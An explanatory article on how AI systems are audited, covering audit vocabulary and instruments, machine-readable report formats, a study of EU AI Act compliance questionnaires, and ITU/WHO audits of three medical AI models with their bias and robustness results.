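# How AI systems are audited, and how audit reports are written for people and machines

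## What an AI audit is and what goes into one

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria, and it ends in reported findings. Regulators audit companies to check whether they obey the law, companies audit their own products, and some laws require companies to use an outside auditor. New York City, for example, has required bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Auditors use three main instruments. A technical test is a procedure run on a model, system or dataset to produce a measurement. A checklist is a fixed list of items that someone marks as met or not met. A questionnaire is a set of questions that people who know the system answer in words or by choosing options.

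Much of the vocabulary comes from older kinds of auditing. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria, which are the requirements used as a reference. Evidence means records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified. A finding is the result of comparing evidence with a criterion, and the auditor reaches the audit conclusion after considering all the findings together. ISO wrote these definitions for audits of management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and processes, but allows other uses if the auditors have the right competence. AI audits often need that extension because they also examine the model itself.

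The term "audit" has no settled definition. *Impact Matters!* (2026) defines it as an independent assessment of a target against articulated expectations, with the aim of holding someone to account. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for those that cover both technology and process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. The criteria are also unsettled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the research literature on AI audits, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and that more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals.

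### Benchmarks, impact assessments and certificates

A benchmark run tests a system on a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. Suppose a council runs a chatbot that advises residents on housing benefit in English, Polish and Bengali, and it answers 376 of 400 test questions correctly. That score of 94% doesn't show whether the chatbot is good enough to give advice on which someone's rent depends, or whether the test questions resemble what residents ask. An audit needs a criterion to judge the score against, and usually some evidence about the organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system or company from one component tested in isolation.

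An impact assessment starts from a different question, namely what harm a system could do and to whom. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) draws the boundary at the output. An impact assessment, typically an internal exercise, ends in an open-ended product such as a ranked list of risks, while an external audit has to reach a determination that others can act on, for example pass or fail. (Real audits are sometimes less crisp than that, and a four-step rating is common enough.)

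Certification is a formal statement that a system or organisation has met a standard. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* makes it the last step of an audit, but many audits end without a certificate. ISO calls an organisation's audit of itself first-party and a customer's audit of its supplier second-party. An independent body carries out third-party audits, which include audits for certification and audits that a statute or regulator requires.

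### From scope to follow-up

The auditor first sets the scope of the audit, which is the system, version, parts of the organisation and period it will cover. For the chatbot, the auditor has to decide whether to include Polish and Bengali. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), agrees the scope with the organisation at an introductory meeting, choosing from thirteen areas, including governance, staff training, statistical accuracy and human review.

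An audit also needs criteria, which *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* says should be conditions that an auditor can verify and give an unambiguous opinion on. "The chatbot is fair to all residents" doesn't meet this requirement. A criterion that does is "The council has tested the chatbot in every language it supports", although it doesn't specify how many questions a test must include.

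Auditors gather evidence from documents and from what they observe themselves. The ICO asks for policies, technical specifications and risk assessments before the audit days, then interviews staff, looks at samples of processing and, where appropriate, tests controls (safeguards the organisation has put in place). In the procedure set out in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, the auditor first forms a preliminary opinion on the assumption that the submitted documents are true, then checks whether they are, for instance by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. There is often little documentation to check. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an industry where developers tend to regard documentation as slow and optional.

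The auditor then reports a finding for each criterion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires the report to state at least whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The ICO typically issues a draft 10 to 15 working days after the audit. The organisation accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation and fills in an action plan with dates and names. The ICO warns that an inspection of three to five days "cannot be deemed to be conclusive".

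Follow-up means checking whether the organisation has done what it agreed to do. Auditors of AI systems have a second reason to return, because the system may have changed since the audit. If the council replaces its chatbot's model, the 94% describes a system that residents no longer use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to come with explicit conditions for their validity and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail, under the slogan "Living assessments, not stale PDFs". How far anyone should trust the result also depends on how independent the auditor is and how much access the developer grants.

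### What each instrument can establish

NIST, the US standards agency, divides security assessment into testing, examination and interviewing, according to definitions reproduced in the IT Law Wiki. Testing compares actual and expected behaviour under specified conditions. Examination means inspecting or studying things, including documents, and interviewing means discussion with people. The instruments of an AI audit fit these categories fairly well, since a checklist usually records the outcome of an examination and a questionnaire is a written interview. NIST also attaches a level of coverage to each method, beginning with a basic representative sample, which matters because a "tested" system can have been asked four questions or four thousand.

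A test is the only one of the three that shows what the system does, but only under the conditions the tester chose. A test in English does not directly show how the system answers in Polish. The test itself can also be faulty. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examines audits that slightly alter benchmark questions to see whether the scores hold up. It argues that bugs in the audit software can by themselves produce a conclusion, and that readers cannot reliably detect this from the reported numbers. Suppose the council's grading script counts any reply containing the word "eligible" as correct whenever the right answer is "eligible". The reply "you are not eligible" would then pass, and a reader could not tell from the 94% that the script was faulty.

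A checklist shows that something exists or that someone did it, provided the tick is true. One item in the ICO's *Governance and accountability in AI* is a documented privacy management framework that senior management has endorsed. The document also describes the risk of having no framework and lists some ways to meet the regulator's expectations, such as evidence that managers have signed off the risks. An auditor can verify that a framework exists and is signed, but needs interviews and samples to find out whether anybody follows it. A checklist is good at catching omissions, but it doesn't distinguish careful work from perfunctory work unless the item spells out the difference.

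Auditors use questionnaires to gather information about purpose, context and judgement. The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Scoping Questionnaire* has nine questions, on matters such as staff numbers, the types of personal data involved, outside suppliers and automated decision-making. It also includes tick-boxes and asks for documents, so it overlaps with other audit instruments. No test would reveal that the council meant its chatbot for simple queries while residents use it to contest decisions. But the person answering a questionnaire may be mistaken, badly informed or keen to please. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) gives two sample audit questions that need different kinds of evidence. A record could quickly settle "Who is the creator of this AI model?", but finding out which steps developers took against bias throughout development requires an account from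 people and evidence to support it.

### Four ways to combine them

The simplest arrangement is to report the results side by side. The dashboard in *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) shows measurements of qualities such as fairness and robustness alongside questionnaire-based assessments of transparency and trustworthiness. The team tried it on credit data and on news coverage of the war in Ukraine. This arrangement keeps the meaning of each result distinct, but the reader has to notice any conflict between them. On the council's checklist, for example, staff have ticked "tested in all supported languages", and the score of 94% appears beside the tick. Most readers will conclude that the chatbot is 94% accurate in three languages.

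Auditors can also use answers to choose tests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* gives the example of a hiring tool that displays candidates in pages, so that people on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. Once a risk assessment has identified this, the auditor who handles the bias statistics should ask whether the chosen metric takes page position into account. For the chatbot, if the questionnaire respondent reports that a third of queries arrive in Polish, that is reason enough to write test questions in Polish. But if the respondent forgets to mention that some queries arrive in Bengali, nobody will test the chatbot in that language.

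The reverse is to use tests to check answers. The auditor sorts the 400 questions in the council's test log by language and finds that all of them are in English. This contradicts the tick on the checklist, so the auditor records it as a finding. The finding shows only that the council's evidence does not support its claim. It does not show that the chatbot gives bad advice in Polish, and the council may have run tests that nobody logged. Still, neither the checklist nor the score could show this mismatch alone, and this is the most useful of the four arrangements for catching false assurances.

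The last way is to merge everything into one score. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a government questionnaire that Teixeira and colleagues discuss, yields a number from answers across six risk areas and two mitigation areas. The ICO's audit spreadsheet works on whole areas of an audit. There ICO auditors give each control a colour, and the colours count as green 1, yellow 2, amber 3 and red 4. The spreadsheet averages them and turns the average into one of four ratings: high, reasonable, limited or very limited. In the dummy data that staff entered to try it out, governance has two greens, a yellow, an amber and a red:

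(1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 2.2, which gives "Reasonable".

Four yellows and an amber also average 2.2, so an area with a serious failure gets the same score as an area with none. The organisation can still see the red control and its recommendation in the full report, but a reader who sees only the rating can't tell there was one. A false answer can even improve a merged score, as the council's unfounded tick would.

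### What "machine-readable" can mean

Waltersdorfer and colleagues observe that audit evidence is often kept as static documents or plain text, so people must extract and analyse it by hand. The usual remedy is to make the evidence machine-readable, which means storing it in labelled fields that a program can extract without interpreting prose. People use "machine-readable" for several things of very different strength.

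In its weakest sense, "machine-readable" means that a program can open the file. In August 2023 the ICO answered a freedom of information request for its AI audit documents by releasing the Excel spreadsheets as PDFs. It could have used CSV, a plain-text table format, but that would have dropped the graphics in the main toolkit. A program can open the toolkit's PDF and copy out the words, but the columns get jumbled, so it is no longer clear which suggested evidence belongs to which control.

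A stronger sense is that the file follows a schema, a formal description of the fields it must or may contain and the type of value each takes. Here is the chatbot finding as a sentence:

> Staff ticked "tested in all supported languages", but the test log contains only English questions, so the council has not shown that anyone tested the chatbot in Polish or Bengali.

And here it is in JSON, a text format that pairs each label with a value:

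```json
{"criterion": "tested in all supported languages",
 "supported": ["en", "pl", "bn"],
 "in_test_log": ["en"],
 "evidence": "test-log.csv",
 "finding": "not met"}
```

YAML, another common format, can hold the same content but replaces most of the punctuation with line breaks and indentation, which many people find easier to write. A program can now compare the two language lists and flag a problem automatically, for this chatbot or many others. However, the value "not met" loses the sentence's distinction between "has not shown" and "did not do". The schema's designer could add a third permitted value, "not shown", but has to think of it beforehand. Another remedy is to keep prose inside the fields. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) stores each finding with an identifier, category, subtype and severity, along with the claim, why it matters,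 the evidence (a file path plus a note) and a suggested fix.

Schema validation is the automatic check that a file follows its schema. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), which proposes structured inventories of what went into an AI system, uses JSON partly because software for this check already exists. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), assessment results for a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system pass validation against a NIST schema. If a schema permits only "met" and "not met", validation would reject a finding of "mostly" but accept "met" even when it is false. A well-designed schema can still make errors easier to find. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) keeps the source passage, the evidence and the auditor's claims in separate fields, which exposes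 reports that make correct claims about the passage but cite invalid evidence.

Two files can each follow a schema and still use the same word to mean different things. One auditor may use "high" for the top of a scale, while the ICO's priority scale places "High" second, below "Urgent". A shared vocabulary, a published set of terms with fixed meanings and identifiers, removes that ambiguity. For example, any program that uses the standard list of language codes will read "bn" in the JSON above as Bengali.

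The most demanding sense is that a program can verify where the file came from and that nobody has altered it. *AuditWeave* (2026) separates the two. Provenance is the chain of sources and steps behind a conclusion, and a complete chain doesn't prove that the record is intact. To check that a file is unaltered, auditors use a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), a study of how AI agents come to succeed at test tasks, recomputed the hashes of the 12 log files behind its report, and all 12 matched. A digital signature adds evidence of who issued the file, and tamper-evident logs make it possible to detect changes to a running record. None of these methods makes the content true. The council could hash and sign its checklist, and the tick would still be unfounded. This level also doesn't strictly require the ones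 below it, since anyone can sign a PDF.

### A report written only for people

The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, the template for the regulator's draft reports, is an example of an audit report designed only for people to read. It opens with an executive summary, a description of the system and charts of the ratings. For the detailed findings, auditors are instructed to copy and paste the text from their working paper and to break up long passages with spacing. A table follows with columns for control measures, non-conformities, recommendations and priority. The table has no column for the evidence behind a non-conformity and no identifiers for findings.

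The working paper is the spreadsheet with the colour scores. For each control, it sets out the objective, the risk and the evidence an auditor might ask for. It is far more orderly than the report, which leaves out much of this structure.

This may be no great loss for the report's intended readers, who are named people at the audited organisation. The template's sample findings describe how product leads circulate a proposal, who approves it and how clients learn of changes, and a field marked "met" could not record those details. The public gets an executive summary. In 2023 the ICO refused to release the full AI audit reports, citing confidentiality and its need for companies' cooperation, and a better file format would not have changed that decision. The template also has a disclaimer that the auditors have tailored the scope and controls to one engagement, and that the report is not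 for comparison with other ICO reports.

The regulator still looks at its audits as a group. According to the National Law Review, the regulator's audits of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024 produced 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. If the audit reports followed this template, someone would have to read the recommendations to learn how many concerned the same fault.

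## Online questionnaires for the EU AI Act

Free online questionnaires for the EU AI Act are usually called compliance checkers by their makers. Someone ticks boxes about an AI system, and the website returns a legal category and a list of duties. The ICO's auditors compare what an organisation tells them with interviews and samples, but these questionnaires have no such step. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 344,000 visits to one checker in May 2026.

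### What an assessment under the Act has to settle

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* explains with examples. It bans some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for recruitment, are legal but must meet strict requirements. The main requirement for limited-risk systems, such as customer-service chatbots, is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, have few requirements. General-purpose AI models, which underlie most chatbots, have separate rules.

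A system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI system is generally high-risk if one of these laws requires an independent assessment of the system itself or of a product that uses it as a safety component.

Duties also depend on the user's role. *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025), the non-profit Future of Life Institute's flowchart of its checker, reproduces the legal definitions. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. So a firm that sells CV-ranking software is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. But an employer that puts its own brand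 on the software takes on the provider's duties.

For high-risk systems, Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The technical documentation must show that the system meets these requirements. Annex IV sets out its minimum contents, which include dated, signed test reports and a description of how the provider developed the system. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

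The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the main dates now in force:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
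| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

Most of the standards for high-risk systems are still in development. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management. An auditor testing "accuracy" under Article 15 today would have to choose the threshold.

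### Forty-eight reports from eight questionnaires

Tao and colleagues looked for checkers as a software developer might, through Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of customised chatbots. They found 45 and inspected them in September 2025. They kept 12 that were open to the public, performed an actual assessment, had a reasonable number of users and relied on the final text of the Act. This selection favours popular free tools, so we don't know whether paid compliance platforms, obscure checkers or newer ones would do better or worse.

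Eight of the 12 are questionnaires. Six of these branch, so each answer determines which question comes next, and the other two give everyone the same questions. The remaining four are two chatbots and two technical tools that analyse documentation or benchmark results.

The team wrote fact sheets for six imaginary cases:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition on its staff (prohibited)
- a provider of CV-screening software (high-risk)
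- an online shop with a chatbot (transparency duties)
- a provider of a general-purpose model
- a company that uses a spam filter (minimal risk)
- a model built only for research (outside the Act)

They then translated each fact sheet into answers for each questionnaire and collected the 48 resulting reports. One of the two annotators had more than three years' research experience in privacy and compliance, and the other worked for a company that tests and certifies technical systems. The reports therefore probably show how the checkers perform when used carefully, and the study did not measure how ordinary users would handle the same questions.

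Tao and colleagues measured the contents of the reports, but they do not report how often the eight checkers agreed with each other or how often they were right. They chose not to set a definitive legal answer for every output, because whether a provision applies can depend on detailed facts and exceptions. That is a fair reason, but it means the study provides no error rate. The team has published the 48 reports, so someone else could count the agreements.

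| Element | Questionnaires whose reports include it, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Risk level | 8 |
| Obligations | 8 |
| Disclaimer, in the report or on the website | 6 |
| Legal justification | 5 |
| Instructions | 5 |
| The user's role under the Act | 4 |
| AI literacy duties (staff training and knowledge) | 3 |
| Whether the object is a model or a system, or similar | 2 |

The missing roles matter most, since a list of duties is of little use to a company that can't tell which ones apply to it. A deployer might try to draw up documentation that only the provider can write, or miss its own duty to monitor the system. The first question in the Future of Life Institute's checker asks for the user's role, and the answer determines which questions follow, but the checker's reports do not state the role. A colleague who receives the report therefore can't tell if the person who filled in the form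 ticked "deployer" by mistake.

The reports also vary in length. Those from Statworx, a consultancy, average 46 words, and those from another company, ARQNXS, average 1,023. To see how definite the reports were, the team counted the sentences that contained at least one of 213 hedging cues, such as "may". On average, 65% of sentences did. The share was higher for the spam filter (73%) than for the CV software (49%), although the spam filter is legally the easier case. Perhaps there was little to report about it apart from caveats. The share of hedged sentences does not measure quality, since some hedges are correct.

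A second count covered 220 sentences with "must", "should" or "need", of which 168 gave no instruction that a reader could carry out. Most of the 168 stated a duty, such as the online shop's duty in one report to follow the transparency obligations under Article 50, point 2. If statements of duty count as useful, the share of unhelpful sentences falls from 76% to 15%. Whether the reports fail on this measure therefore depends on the checker's purpose, and several checkers offer only classification.

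All eight questionnaires cover the EU AI Act's bans and high-risk classification. Only the ARQNXS questionnaire covers Articles 9 to 14, and none covers Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For Articles 9 to 15, a provider needs test results, logs and documents, which ticking boxes in a questionnaire cannot replace.

### A stadium camera in two checkers

Suppose a firm develops a face-recognition system for football stadiums. Cameras compare everyone at the gate with the club's own list of banned fans in real time, without police involvement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5 bans real-time biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with three narrow exceptions. This ban does not seem to cover the club's private use. The European Commission's *Biometrics* lists remote biometric identification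 as a high-risk use under Annex III, where other laws permit it. The system is therefore most likely high-risk, and data protection law may still forbid it.

In the Future of Life Institute flowchart, the firm identifies itself as a provider and reports no changes to an existing system. It answers "none of the above" to the two lists of regulated products, then ticks "Biometrics" in the list of Annex III uses. It answers yes when asked whether the system poses a significant risk of harm, and the checker marks the system as high-risk. A later list of functions includes "Real-time remote biometrics", which the firm ticks because it describes the stadium system. The checker then adds the status "Prohibited".

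The checker from Trail ML, a software company, words this option as real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. The firm using the checker can truthfully leave it unticked, so the ban does not appear in its result. The two results differ because of the words "for law enforcement". The Future of Life Institute's form links to Article 5 for users who are unsure, but someone who sees their own product plainly described has little reason to feel unsure.

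Tao and colleagues compared these wordings separately from their six cases and found a harsher version in the Risk Navigator. A joint venture of the TÜV testing companies developed that tool, according to PresseBox's *This free tool helps to classify AI*. Selecting "real-time biometric identification" immediately produced a prohibited result, and users could continue only by choosing "none of the practices mentioned", so the stadium firm would have to give a false answer to reach the right category.

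Providers can also easily err in the other direction. In the flowchart, a provider of CV-ranking software is instructed to answer no to the question about significant risk if, for example, the system only performs a preparatory task. A provider could sincerely believe that its ranking is preparatory because a recruiter reviews it afterwards. Answering no removes the high-risk label, though the provider must still document its reasoning and register the system. According to a note beneath the question, systems that profile people are always high-risk, but the form has no separate question about profiling, so there is no second answer to compare with the first. None of the 12 checkers in the study visibly tested users' answers for consistency before giving a legal conclusion. A company can also go back and try other answers to get a lighter result.

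Some errors are in the questionnaires' branching logic. The changelog of the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* records a bug, fixed in March 2024, that kept deployers from being shown their obligations. Until April 2025 the form treated authorised representatives, who act in the EU on a provider's behalf, as providers. In August 2026 the page still cited the June 2024 text of the Act as its basis. Its flowchart therefore lists machinery among the products that can trigger the full high-risk rules, although the European Parliament and Council have since moved machinery to a group governed mostly by sectoral law. Outsiders can find such errors because the institute publishes the checker's logic, but five of the eight questionnaires disclose little or nothing about theirs.

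### Sorting systems and sending them on

Classifying a system under the Act depends on facts that people have to supply, such as who sells the system, under whose name and in which country. Questionnaires collect these facts with little enough effort that a company can use them on every system it owns. They also apply fixed rules, so the same answers always produce the same result. One of the chatbots in the study was less consistent. Given an identical prompt, the chatbot classified a system as prohibited when running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model and as high-risk when running on GPT-5.

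These questionnaires are best used as a first sort, with the result determining the next step. If the CV software is rated "high-risk", its provider should move on to the Annex IV documentation and to tests of accuracy and bias. A provider whose spam filter is rated "minimal risk" can reasonably stop there, once a second person has read the answers. The European Commission rightly presents its *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, a beta version, only as a way to help users understand which rules may apply.

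Anyone who receives a checker's result also needs the answers that produced it. Tao and colleagues recommend that checkers export the facts entered, the assumptions, the path through the questions and the result, so that someone can rerun the assessment when the system or the law changes. A reviewer could then also see that the stadium firm's "Prohibited" result came from a single box. Exporting this record should be easy, because a branching form already holds its answers as data, and the Dutch government's reporting standard has a place for the path.

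A stored path contains only what the user declared, so checking it means comparing the declaration with documents or tests. For *AIREG-BENCH* (2025), legal experts read 120 excerpts of technical documentation and judged whether the system in each violated particular articles of the Act. A language model wrote the excerpts about fictional systems, so the results don't measure how well real companies comply. But an expert who reads how a provider selected its training data can conclude that the selection was inadequate, whereas a questionnaire records only the provider's own judgment.

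Official use of questionnaires is likely to grow. The European Parliament and Council have told the Commission's AI Office to develop a questionnaire template, including an automated tool, for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers of high-risk systems must carry out. Of the eight questionnaires in the study, only the Future of Life Institute's covers that duty, with a statement that the deployer needs to carry out an assessment.

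## Health AI audits by an ITU and WHO group

The online questionnaires for the EU AI Act rely only on what the user declares, but one audit procedure for medical AI also has engineers test the model after the developer answers a questionnaire. The procedure comes from the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, ran with the World Health Organization (WHO) from 2018 to 2023. *ML4H Auditing* (Oala, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of the procedure on three systems: one that looks for eye disease caused by diabetes, one that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease, and one that sorts blood cells to help diagnose leukaemia. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021) described the procedure in an editorial, *Machine Learning for Health*.

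### Why accuracy is not enough in medicine

Oala and colleagues argued in 2021 that existing procedures for approving medical devices may miss the ways machine learning fails. An image classifier can give a different answer after a change to the image that would not affect a doctor's decision, and its accuracy in one hospital may not hold in another. An audit therefore needs technical tests. It also needs clinical evidence, because an accurate model can still be useless in a clinic. Clinical evaluators check, for example, whether the test patients resemble the people the tool will be used on. For regulatory evidence, auditors compare the tool with device law and technical standards. The focus group turned these requirements into a checklist that marks which items to do first when time is short.

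The three belong together because the medical purpose determines which technical results matter. Diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in the first trial, can cause blindness. In screening for it, a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the share of cases missed matters more than accuracy. The purpose also affects which images belong in the test. Between 10% and 20% of the developer's retina photographs were too poor to grade, and the test set excluded such images. That is fine for measuring how well the model reads good photographs, but a clinic also has to deal with patients whose photographs can't be graded.

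Under the 2021 plan, an independent body, perhaps a government appointee, would carry out the audits with a team of technical, clinical and regulatory experts. For the trials, however, Oala and colleagues chose models whose developers were able to share them. Arun Shroff of xtend.ai, the company behind the retinopathy model, is a co-author of the paper. The trials focused on technical tests and did not attempt clinical validation.

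### From questionnaire to report card

The procedure has four steps. The developer hands over the model and data, then test engineers study them, run the tests in consultation with the developer, and write the report.

The developer also fills in ITU's *WG-DAISAM Metrics and measures paper questionnaire* (2020). Its 75 questions cover the model, its intended use, the data, legal aspects, ethics, evaluation and caveats. They include who labelled the images, which patients the developer excluded and whether the model does worse for some groups. In the trials, the questionnaire took half an hour to two hours to complete, and developers said it helped them review their own work critically. The form also accepts yes or no without further explanation, so a busy developer can complete it while disclosing little.

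The engineers then test for three things. For bias, they used Aequitas, an open-source toolkit that compares error rates between groups of patients. Two rates mattered most to them:

- The false negative rate is the share of people with the disease whom the model misses.
- The false omission rate is the share of people with a negative result who do have the disease.

Aequitas divides each group's rate by the rate for a reference group, here the largest one, and labels the result fair if it is between 0.8 and 1.25.

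For robustness, the engineers altered the inputs, for example by blurring an image, and measured how much worse the model did:

corruption error = (error rate on altered inputs − normal error rate) / error rate on altered inputs

They averaged the error rate on altered inputs over three strengths of alteration. If a model normally gets 20% of images wrong and blurring raises this to 40%, the corruption error is 0.5, because blurring accounts for half of the errors.

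Interpretability tests are meant to show which parts of an input the model relied on. For an image, the result is usually a heat map. Looking through thousands of heat maps by hand is impractical, so the engineers used software to group similar ones and discussed typical examples with the developers.

The results go into ITU's *DAISAM Audit Reporting Template* (2020), a report card with 57 fields on three sheets, one each for the data, the model and the summary findings.

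### Missed cases in the retinopathy audit

Xtend.ai's model sorts photographs of the retina into healthy and diseased. The training images came from patients in India. The test set had 848 images, half of them showing disease, and the model classified 89.5% correctly.

One question on the form is whether avoiding false positives or avoiding false negatives has higher priority. The answer for this model was false negatives. In line with that, the engineers gave most weight to the false negative and false omission rates, and calculated them by age, sex and years with diabetes. These are the results for sex and the main age groups:

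| Group | People | False negative rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40–49 | 191 | 12% | 11% |
| Aged 50–59 (reference for age) | 322 | 8% | 8% |
| Aged 60–69 | 181 | 13% | 17% |
| Aged 70 and over | 36 | 17% | 29% |
| Women | 336 | 9% | 7% |
| Men (reference for sex) | 512 | 12% | 14% |

The model did worst on people aged 70 and over. Its false negative rate for them was 2.22 times the rate for people in their fifties, and its false omission rate was 3.43 times as high, so Aequitas marked both as unfair. This group made up only 4% of the test set, too little for the problem to show in the overall accuracy. According to the report card, the evaluation data represented the relevant subgroups, but it included only 36 people of that age.

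Thirty-six people is a small sample, though, and the published rates imply that the model missed four of the 23 who had the disease. The published confidence interval for the false negative rate, 5% to 30%, appears to be based on all 36 people. With only the 23, the same method gives about 2% to 33%, and both ranges include the reference group's 8%. The false omission rate also rises with the prevalence of the disease, which was higher in the oldest group. The audit therefore found a good reason to test the model on more elderly patients, but it did not prove that the model performs worse for them. Oala and colleagues likewise called for further analysis.

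Another problem was apparent without statistics. The developer's stated aim was to detect the disease early, but the training labels counted mild retinopathy as healthy. The engineers told the developer that a model which only separates healthy from diseased does not meet that aim. They also could not tell whether the 63% of test patients with a recorded diabetes duration of zero years had diabetes at all.

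The robustness test covered 16 kinds of alteration, and the mean corruption error was 0.63. Changes in brightness raised the error rate from 22% to 49%, and simulated frost raised it to 99%. Oala and colleagues describe the model's robustness to brightness as high, which makes sense only in comparison with the other alterations. The starting error rate of 22% does not match the model's accuracy of 89.5%, which implies an error rate of 10.5%. Perhaps the engineers counted an error whenever the model rejected an image as ungradable, but the paper does not explain the difference. The heat maps were too noisy to group, which the engineers took as a sign that the model ignores relevant structures such as arteries. They recommended further investigation.

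Almost none of this appears in the report card. The completed card in the paper's appendix gives an accuracy of 0.90 but no results by age or sex, or for robustness or interpretability, and the template has no specific fields for them. The engineers could have put the age finding under "Weaknesses/Limitations", but that field mentions only that the training images came from Indian-made cameras. The card still describes the model as a tool for early detection. Eight of the 19 summary fields, including "Harms", contain only "TBD", and the entry under "Safety Implication" is about secure servers rather than patient safety. A hospital that received only the card would not learn that the model had missed about one in six of the older patients with the disease.

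The card's labels are fixed, but its fields hold free text, which makes the contents hard for a program to check. One field gives a sample size of 82,010 images, and another gives a total dataset of 4,240. The test images probably came from the smaller set, since a fifth of 4,240 is 848. A program could extract both totals but could not tell whether they should agree.

### The Alzheimer's and leukaemia audits

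Neuroscientists in Switzerland built the Alzheimer's model, which uses the volumes of brain regions in MRI scans together with age and sex, and described it as a clinical diagnostic tool. The two research datasets available for the audit covered 2,254 people, but the developers had dropped the 1,472 (65%) whose status was mild cognitive impairment or "other", and did not mention this in the questionnaire. The accuracy of 80.6% therefore applies to an easier task than the one doctors face, because it leaves out the people between healthy and ill. The developers were working on including people with mild cognitive impairment, which reduced performance significantly.

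They had also kept no separate test data. The engineers retrained the model on 586 people and tested it on the other 196, so they audited a close copy of the original. It missed 15% of cases in one dataset and 31% in the other, a gap that the overall accuracy does not show. It also missed half of the cases among people in their fifties, but that group had only seven members, and the published rates imply two missed cases out of four. The interpretability results were more reassuring, because the representative explanations all involved the entorhinal area, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early.

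In the robustness test, swapping everyone's recorded sex caused only four more errors. The strongest noise on the brain volumes reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing or below. The mean corruption error was 0.18, compared with 0.63 for the retinopathy model. This low average partly reflects the choice of alterations, since five of the eight changed only age or sex.

The leukaemia model sorts images of single white blood cells into 15 types. The data were 18,365 images from a Munich hospital, taken from 100 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and 100 people without a malignant disease. The developers reported sensitivity and precision above 0.9 for cell types with more than 400 images. The engineers could not test for bias because they had no information about the patients. Heat maps indicated that the model relied on the cell and not the background, as a doctor would want.

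To test robustness, the engineers used 73 images, of which the model classified 53 correctly before they were altered. After a change in brightness, it classified eight correctly and was often confident in its wrong answers. The engineers considered brightness one of the most plausible alterations in practice, so this is a serious weakness if the result is sound. However, the model got exactly eight right at all three strengths of the brightness change, including the weakest, which is strange enough that someone should check the test software for a fault.

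The main text of the paper describes the leukaemia model as robust against most alterations, but according to the figures in the appendix, 10 of the 16 alterations raised the average error rate above 70%, from a normal rate of 27%.

### Standard steps and tests for each case

The three audits followed the same steps, but their tests differed in almost every respect. The engineers used different explanation methods for each model, partly because the leukaemia model ran on old software that newer tools did not support. The image alterations came from a benchmark for everyday photographs, so they included fog and frost. The retinopathy developer pointed out that these do not occur in eye photography. A more useful test for blood samples would imitate how cells change as a sample ages, but no standard method for this existed.

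After feedback from the leukaemia developers, the engineers disregarded five alterations: fog, frost, motion blur, contrast and colour saturation. Contrast and saturation are harder to dismiss than fog, because staining and microscopes vary between laboratories. Developers know which alterations are realistic, but they have an interest in the result, so an independent clinician would be a better person to make that choice.

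Fitting the tests to the case also makes results harder to compare. The original corruption error is measured against a baseline model, because some alterations are harder than others. The engineers had no baseline, so they compared each model with itself. Their scores can show which alterations affect a given model most, but can't be used to rank the three models.

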